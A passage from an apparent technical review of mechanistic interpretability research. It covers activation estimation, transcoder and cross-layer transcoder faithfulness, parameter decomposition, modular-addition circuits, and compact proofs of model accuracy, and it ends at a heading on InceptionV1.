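### Estimates without running the network

ARC has since moved further from reading individual neurons. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the input distribution and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. It treats each distribution as roughly normal and tracks the most important deviations. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same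 error. They often took longer to run, because ARC hadn't optimised the code for real hardware.

These networks had random weights. Training can make complicated deviations from a normal distribution matter, such as the precise cancellation in the 10-parameter model, and the method doesn't track them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks, but the RNN in the open challenge applies its weights ten times in a row.

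ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd also launched a public contest in 2026 for estimating the activations of random networks. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and notes that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. In *predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry reports that the leading approach in the first phase was still to run the network on well-chosen random inputs and take the average.

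## Toy networks whose true mechanism is known in advance

ARC could not check its partial account of the 432-parameter network against a known mechanism, because the network had been trained and nobody knew how it worked. Other researchers build a mechanism into a small network by hand, or choose a task that seems to allow only one, and then check whether an interpretability method finds it. Transcoders have failed two such tests, even though they reproduced the networks' outputs well. Parameter decomposition has mostly passed, but one of its main test networks turned out to work differently from how its designers thought.

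### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Chris Olah of Anthropic gives the simplest example. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that takes the absolute value of every entry in a list:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most entries in each list are zero, and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The right description has two units per entry, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on such lists finds almost exactly these units.

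Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), come up again and again, in one experiment 5% of the time. The network does nothing special with p, but the transcoder gained a latent that does. It adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the input to the ReLU is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. This input equals 1 at p, so the latent outputs p, and it is positive only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all positive.

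The sparsity penalty encourages this because the correct description of p needs three active latents and the memorised one needs only one. The ordinary latents for the first three entries must then be off at p, and Olah found that they had shifted accordingly. For instance, a latent that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) instead of ReLU(x₁) is off at p and still correct when x₁ is the only nonzero entry. But it also turns on when x₂ is −1 and everything else is zero, so memorising p reduces accuracy somewhat on other inputs. The amount of memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

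Real training text contains many repeated passages, and language models memorise some of them. A transcoder latent for a repeated passage may therefore correctly reflect the model's own memorisation, but it looks the same when only the transcoder has memorised the passage.

### Matching Jacobians

The two descriptions give the same output at p but have different derivatives there. In the real network, raising x₁ a little raises only y₁, so for the first three entries the Jacobian is the 3 × 3 identity matrix. With the memorised latent above, raising x₁ raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ equally, and the Jacobian is a block of nine ones. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

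‖J_MLP − J_TC‖_F²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In the example it is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a large layer, so Olah uses an equivalent average over random vectors v,

E_v K ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

where K is a constant that depends on how v is scaled. Each product Jv is the change in output for a small step in the direction v, which is cheap to compute. For v = (1, −1, 0), the real network's output changes by (1, −1, 0) per unit of step, and the memorised latent's doesn't change at all.

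Comparing Jacobians is also useful more generally, because reordering a ReLU layer's neurons, or rescaling their weights as ARC did with its 10-parameter model, changes the weights but not the function the layer computes or its Jacobian.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent, though the latents for the first three entries stayed slightly off. Olah calls the result preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. He also describes how a transcoder can get around the penalty with a latent that has large weights and a very negative bias. Such a latent is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on the size of activations, but its large derivative can cancel a mismatch in the Jacobian. In a network with superposition, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian will have one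 large singular value for that feature and perhaps nine small ones that are only side effects of the sharing.

The argument also applies only to a single layer. The one-matrix transcoder in the previous section matches the Jacobian of ARC's hand-built network everywhere but leaves out both ReLU steps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) scores transcoders on Gemma 3, a trained language model, by comparing Jacobians in a similar way.

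None of this makes SAEs a safer choice. Olah considers an SAE more forgiving because its directions can describe the activations correctly even if the network doesn't compute with them. But *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a test model with known features, a transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for an SAE's. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can copy its input using convenient directions unrelated to the mechanism, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does. The absolute-value model shows that this requirement isn't always enough to recover the true mechanism.

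### How a cross-layer transcoder turns two steps into one

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have more freedom, since each latent can write to every later layer. To see what they do with it, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

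e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If it is the other way round, f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both are zero. So e + f is 1 exactly when the first XOR is true, and g + h does the same for the second. The single neuron in the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

All nine quantities have separate dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

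Lange and colleagues trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the correct mechanism. The second one read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the whole expression was true. The CLT also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer latents were ever active, and eight first-layer latents produced the outputs of both layers. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly along with the intermediate values. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

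A simplified version shows how one step can be enough. The latent

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. Adding three similar latents for the other true cases gives the correct i every time. On that first input, the real network has e = g = 1 and i = 1, and setting e to zero changes i to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the simplified CLT, i doesn't depend on e, so it stays at 1. This is the same mistake as in the earlier chain of three copies.

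The training loss favors this mistake because a faithful description needs a second-layer latent to be active whenever the expression is true, and the shortcut doesn't. A first-layer latent that is already active can write to later layers without increasing the number of active latents. Some sparsity penalties also depend on how strongly a latent writes, but they usually measure the length of all its output vectors joined into one. The penalty for writing equally strongly to nine layers is then √9 = 3 times the penalty for writing to one, while the penalty for nine separate latents would be 9 times as large.

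Shortcuts usually need more latents in total, but the penalty depends on how many are active at once, so the need for a larger dictionary does not prevent them. With ten XORs instead of two, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true cases to recognise, but only one of the 1,024 latents would be active at a time. Lange and colleagues accept that such lookup tables may not be feasible for the much larger input spaces of real models.

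### Would unusual inputs expose the shortcut?

A reader of an early write-up suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. The reader thought faithfulness matters as a question of whether an explanation predicts what the network does in new situations, so the write-up should show a case where it doesn't. In the simplified version above, this happens when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The network has e = 2 and outputs i = 1, but all four shortcut latents are zero.

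The researchers liked the idea and thought it might work on language models too, but did not accept that faithfulness is the same as correct behaviour on new inputs. For example, two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

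In practice, the test can prove an explanation wrong by finding a disagreement on an unusual input, but it can't prove the explanation right. The reader replied that he only cares about unfaithfulness that leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Someone who wants to edit the network needs more than correct predictions, because an edit changes the intermediate steps.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

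Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer. In the CLT's graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because its dictionaries came from two different teams.

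They also compared explanations of a single prediction. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from the words before it. The per-layer transcoders had late-layer latents for forms of "sell" and others for present-tense verbs in lists. The latter were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and none of 20 controls. Steering them negatively changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no counterpart to these latents and suggested that the model simply looks up a memorised text.

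The steering results make it likely that the verb latents correspond to something the model uses, and that the CLT missed it. They don't show how much of the prediction is memorised, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this example.

Later evidence from a larger model partly fits their theory. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base with a fixed total of 360 active latents per token, which training could distribute freely across the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.90. But layer 16, in the middle of the model where reconstruction is hardest, received the most, at 14.36. If CLTs were moving most computation to the start of the model, the middle layers should have received fewer.

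The obvious remedy is to penalise a latent separately for each layer it writes to. Lange and colleagues had not tested this, and a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in the distribution of active latents across layers.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids replacing the network with a different one. It writes the list of all weights as a sum of components,

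θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and treats each component as a candidate mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and keeps only the most influential ones. It then trains these to give the original output without the rest. Two further terms in the loss make all the components add up to the original weights and keep each component simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

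APD must be given the rough number of components that should be active, and it gives the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with random ablations. Their method, SPD, splits every weight matrix into rank-one matrices, u vᵀ. For each input, small auxiliary networks give each rank-one matrix an importance g between 0 and 1, and training multiplies the matrix by a random number between g and 1. The output has to stay the same while a penalty pushes g towards zero. A rank-one matrix can therefore have a low g only if removing any fraction of it leaves the output unchanged.

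Both groups began with a standard toy model of superposition, x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which compresses sparse features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and when only that feature is present, the other columns have almost no effect, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. A singular value decomposition can't find these components, because with five features in two dimensions it returns at most two. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the components and the true columns, and the ratio of their lengths, both of which would ideally be 1.

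| Test network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD gets the directions right but makes the components too short, much as an SAE's penalty shrinks its latents. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. A transcoder could become sparser by splitting this linear step among more and more latents. APD failed on this network, but SPD found five components for the columns of W and two for the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the fewest that can sum to it.

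### A test with the wrong answer key

A harder test network, the "compressed computation" model, must compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Its inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used roughly the same neurons that the network uses for that function. When Braun and colleagues ablated half the components but kept those for the active inputs, the error rose only a little, but it rose a lot when they ablated those too. Some components also computed part of a second function.

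Like APD, SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts. But it found that the matrix leading out of them was a single block of rank 50, whereas APD had found about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong here because of a badly chosen setting. They say they had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so this matrix had no known mechanism to check against.

Then the premise of the test came into doubt. A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network did better than this, which suggested that it was computing all 100 in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The random input directions are not quite at right angles, so each input leaks slightly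 into the outputs for the others. The neurons in effect have to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is the matrix that corrects the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network already trained with the leaks also returned to the simple solution's loss as soon as they trained it further without them. The network had been gaining by correcting the leaks.

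SPD's 100 parts may describe the first matrix accurately, but they are weak evidence that the method can separate functions that share neurons. In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic pointed out that the 100 input directions are linearly independent, so any matrix that acts on them can be written as 100 parts, one per input. One of SPD's authors disputed other parts of the criticism but agreed that the network was a worse test than they had hoped. The same doubt applies to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which aimed a version of parameter decomposition at three chosen inputs of this network and recovered exactly three components.

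Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a better test network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, and with it the leaks, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Under the squared loss, one error of 1 is as bad as four errors of ½. Under the fourth-power loss it is as bad as sixteen, so ignoring half of the functions results in a very high loss. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input turns on its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's set of neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. Given the sets, weights described by three numbers give a loss within 13% of the trained network's, while computing only half the functions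 gives a loss about 28 times as high. They plan to use this network to test APD and SPD.

### Do mechanisms add up to the weights?

APD and SPD both assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms, each of which can do its job without the others. The toy model of superposition is an easy case, because every number in W belongs to one column and so to one mechanism. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of APD, has described a case where the assumption fails. Suppose three features share a plane, with unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ pointing 120° apart, and a matrix multiplies everything by 5. The natural mechanism for the first feature is 5v₁v₁ᵀ, which turns v₁ into 5v₁. But the three mechanisms together give

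5v₁v₁ᵀ + 5v₂v₂ᵀ + 5v₃v₃ᵀ = ((7.5, 0), (0, 7.5))

which is 7.5 times the identity matrix, not 5 times. The directions overlap, so each mechanism also acts on the other two features. Making each one a third smaller corrects the sum, but then the first mechanism alone turns v₁ into only 3.33v₁. The rest comes from the other two mechanisms, which were supposed to be unnecessary.

No other split by feature works either. Since v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 must do the same to v₁, so no edit to the matrix can remove one feature and leave the other two unchanged. APD would treat the whole matrix as one component, which Heimersheim agrees is correct. His example rules out a separate mechanism for every feature, but it isn't a counterexample to parameter decomposition.

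Nonlinear networks are a more serious problem for the assumption. A ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing the weights for one mechanism can shift the point at which the neuron turns on for another. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) raise a related doubt in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If two features share one dimension with opposite signs and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, but adding a separate weight for each would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but they find this less natural when features overlap only partly and need somewhat different weights. They suggest that the combined weight may then be closer to the largest separate weight than to the sum.

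In the online discussion, SPD's author replied that the weights of the separate circuits do add up to the network's weights in the existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition. He said he had not managed to find a general construction in which they don't. He added that although a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, a network can't have more circuits than weights. These arguments concern networks that people designed, and training may produce something different.

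Heimersheim also distinguishes this assumption from mechanistic faithfulness, which is weaker. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, mechanistic faithfulness requires that some set of weights runs A and B without C, and likewise for every other combination, but those weights need not be the original ones minus a fixed part for C. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) still makes the stronger assumption. It applies parameter decomposition to a 67-million-parameter language model, the method's largest application so far, and replaces SPD's random ablations with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

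## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means finding the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Their analyses of the weights, the activations and the effects of ablation all supported the same mechanism. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called this strong evidence of "a completely understandable algorithm". Later work has confirmed which quantities such networks use, but researchers still disagree about how the networks combine them.

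The input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, and no normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Nanda and colleagues set out to explain it.

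### Addition as rotation

The hour hand of a clock adds modulo 12. Each number a sits at an angle of 30° × a, adding numbers means adding angles, and full turns make no difference. A network can store an angle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and combine two angles with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 11 + 4 on the clock, w is 30° and the angles are 330° and 120°. The cosine of the sum is 0.866 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.866 = 0, and the sine is (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The angle is therefore 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

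The network then needs a logit for every possible answer c, which it gets from

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller otherwise. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the output weights can store them, which makes the step linear.

Modulo 113, the angle per unit is w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of turns that the numbers from 0 to 112 make around the circle. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, scores 1, but with k = 14 the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The answer 15 scores 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418 at these frequencies. With equal weights, its total is 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

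### Three kinds of evidence

The activations repeat at regular intervals as a and b change. For example, one attention head's pattern has frequency 35, and one neuron's activation has frequency 42. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

The weights have the same structure. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Applied to the embedding matrix, it gives only six frequencies that aren't negligible, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The matrix from the MLP's neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along these ten directions, the MLP's activations are close to multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and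 sin(w(a+b)), which explain 93–98% of their variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

When Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies in the logits, removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing any other did no harm. Removing all the others together reduced the loss by 70%, so they had been adding noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

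Any of these results could have contradicted the others, so their agreement is good evidence that the network represents numbers as points on five circles. But they all concern which frequencies matter. The identities require multiplying cosines, but a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activations but did not derive how the weights carry out the multiplication.

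### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described another way to add on a circle. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy and arranged their embeddings in circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that ordinary attention was multiplying as the identities require, which they named the clock algorithm. Constant attention can't multiply its inputs, so those transformers used a different method, called the pizza algorithm.

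The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. For 11 + 4 on the clock face, the midpoint lies at 45°. Doubling that angle gives 90°, the right answer. The midpoint's angle sometimes differs from the average of the two angles by 180°, but doubling turns that difference into a full turn. ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs.

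The method fails when a and b lie opposite each other. Both 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, although the answers are 0 and 2. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and the same factor appears in the logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

With several frequencies, a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others.

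Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. It should be near 100% for a network that starts by averaging the two embeddings, but not for one that multiplies them, since the derivatives of xy are y and x. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies overall. It is near 0 if the difference between a and b explains most of the variation. Zhong and colleagues also cut the embeddings down to their three main circles.

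| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. As the share of ordinary attention used in training increased, the resulting networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza type to the clock type. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings.

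Evidence of the kind that Nanda and colleagues collected for circles and frequencies would not have separated the two algorithms.

### Each neuron as a term in an integral

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. They trained constant-attention networks modulo 59 and described each neuron's weights by a frequency and a phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted. For the main frequency of each neuron, the phase of the output weights was almost exactly twice the phase φ of the input weights. Leaving out the distance factor, a neuron's contribution to the logit of c is then proportional to

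ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

Each neuron has a different φ, and together they cover the circle fairly evenly. Adding up their contributions approximates the integral over all phases, which has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron is like one of the thin rectangles that together approximate the area under a curve, so no single neuron computes the answer. A neuron's phase sets its rectangle's position, and the size of its weights sets the width. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases would give the integral to within 18% of its peak value, and sixteen would give it to within 4%. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the measured error was 3–5%, depending on the frequency. The trained phases are not perfectly evenly spaced, which limits the accuracy.

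They also found that the clock formula fitted this network's logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network had constant attention. The reason was a small second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this term favors the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm fails. The total resembles the clock algorithm's output, so a good fit to the clock formula, such as the 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured, is weak evidence that a network uses that algorithm.

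### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock doesn't arise in ordinary training. They took two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one of each type, and grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency. For each group, they collected the inputs to the ReLUs over all pairs of numbers. The clock algorithm should place these points on a circle, because the inputs would depend only on a + b. Averaging two points on a circle should instead fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

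They explain this with a simple model in which the input to each neuron's ReLU is

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

The group's inputs form a disc if the two phases are equal and a torus, a doughnut-like surface in four dimensions, if they are independent. The clock's circle cannot occur in this model as long as both phases have the same distribution. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and found nearly equal phases with either kind of attention. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, produced a torus.

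This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer give their MLPs much the same input. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in gradients and logits remain, so whether the two kinds use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a description general enough to cover clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number modulo 91 follows from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use this way, but a neuron with one frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Several frequencies give overlapping groups, and the right answer is in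 all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. The description covers different kinds of networks because it leaves out how each one computes its groups.

Work in 2026 has mostly supported the picture of many neurons with different phases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained plain two-layer ReLU networks to add modulo 23 and again found doubled phases, spread evenly within each frequency. They liken the sum over neurons to a majority vote that cancels the errors of individual neurons. Their theory, developed mainly for neurons that square their input, also explains that each neuron ends up with one frequency because the frequency with the largest initial size and best-aligned phases grows fastest during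 training.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the phases can be random. If the two input phases are independent and the output phase is their sum, the probability that a ReLU network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The doubled phase is the case where both input phases are equal. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers given as pictures.

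### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof tests how complete an explanation is by using it to guarantee a network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, which the section on tiny recurrent networks describes. The method uses a program that takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, along with a proof that the bound holds for any weights. The program could run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy, but this is slow. It could also return zero every time, which is fast but gives a useless bound. An explanation should let the program skip most of the inputs and still return a high bound.

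Gross and colleagues compare the worst-case allowances in such a proof to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most damage. Here are their results for four numbers between 0 and 63, averaged over 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check each path through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
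| Also use how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much freedom the proof leaves to the unexplained parts. In the last row, the explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. This explanation is nearly right, but the proof has to allow for its small errors, and those allowances add up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Surprise accounting does too.

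Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the integral, bounding the MLP's error in time proportional to the number of its parameters, without running it on all pairs. The bounds were 48–70% of the integral's average size, far above the measured error of 3–5%. Part of the gap arises because errors from crowded stretches of phases partly cancel errors from sparse ones, and they had no efficient way to prove how much. They also trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output weights shared a main frequency. Within those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median bound for these was 40%, against 85% for a naive method. These bounds apply to only one layer, so they do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

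### A proof that decides between explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare explanations directly. Its networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the effect of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Modular addition is a simpler operation of the same general kind.

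According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron instead responds to a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move a particular object to a particular place. Wu and colleagues later found both patterns in every network they examined. But when they turned Stander and colleagues' explanation into a proof, it guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%, and they got no useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

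Their own explanation also covers how the neurons fit together. The weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap around, and there is a neuron for every pair of these vectors. In an idealised network built this way, all inputs are equivalent, so one run checks all 14,400. The program then calculates the most that the real logits could differ from the idealised ones. If this is smaller than the idealised network's margin for the right answer, the real network must be right too.

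This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. For most of the others, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero. Wu and colleagues looked into these failures and found that the explanation didn't fit many of the networks, which lacked some of the pairs or used inconsistent weights for them.

Causal tests were less informative. Stander and colleagues intervened on the network and found results compatible with their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not work as the explanation described, and the results went in the same direction. A high guarantee therefore supports an explanation much more strongly than these interventions did. A guarantee of zero is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be partly right or the proof may be unnecessarily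 cautious.

### What crosscoders leave unexplained

Writing these proofs by hand for each network is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to derive them from a crosscoder, a type of SAE that covers many layers at once. It reads the activations at all of those layers, turns them into a single set of latents and reconstructs every layer from that set. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

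error after layer l ≤ K_l · (error before it) + new error in layer l

K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K_l is 2 for every layer, an error of 0.1 can grow to 1.6 after four layers, even if no layer adds new error. For the 33-million-parameter story-writing model in the study, the bounds were useful within single MLP layers but guaranteed nothing for the whole model.

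Part of the new error is informative because it reflects how latents interact in the MLP. If each latent affected the MLP independently, the layer's output would be the sum of what each latent produces alone. A ReLU breaks this rule when several latents feed the same neuron, since one latent can determine whether another gets through. The study measures this interaction by adding up the influence of all but the strongest latent at each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent supplied only 30% of the total on average. A list of active latents therefore leaves out much of what the MLP does with them.

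Adding a penalty on the interactions during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one middle layer, the researchers kept only the strongest latent at each neuron. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty concentrated the influence further but halved the model performance that the full reconstruction recovered.

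## Curve detectors, sparse features and linear regions in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. Researchers studying modular addition knew what the network had to compute and only had to find out how. Nobody can write down a formula for recognising a dog, so researchers studying InceptionV1 also have to work out what each part of the network is for.

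The network is convolutional, so each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A layer's output is a grid of activation vectors, one for each position, and a neuron is one entry of these vectors. Most of the work on InceptionV1 concerns its first five layers, especially the fifth, mixed3b.

### Seven arguments about ten neurons

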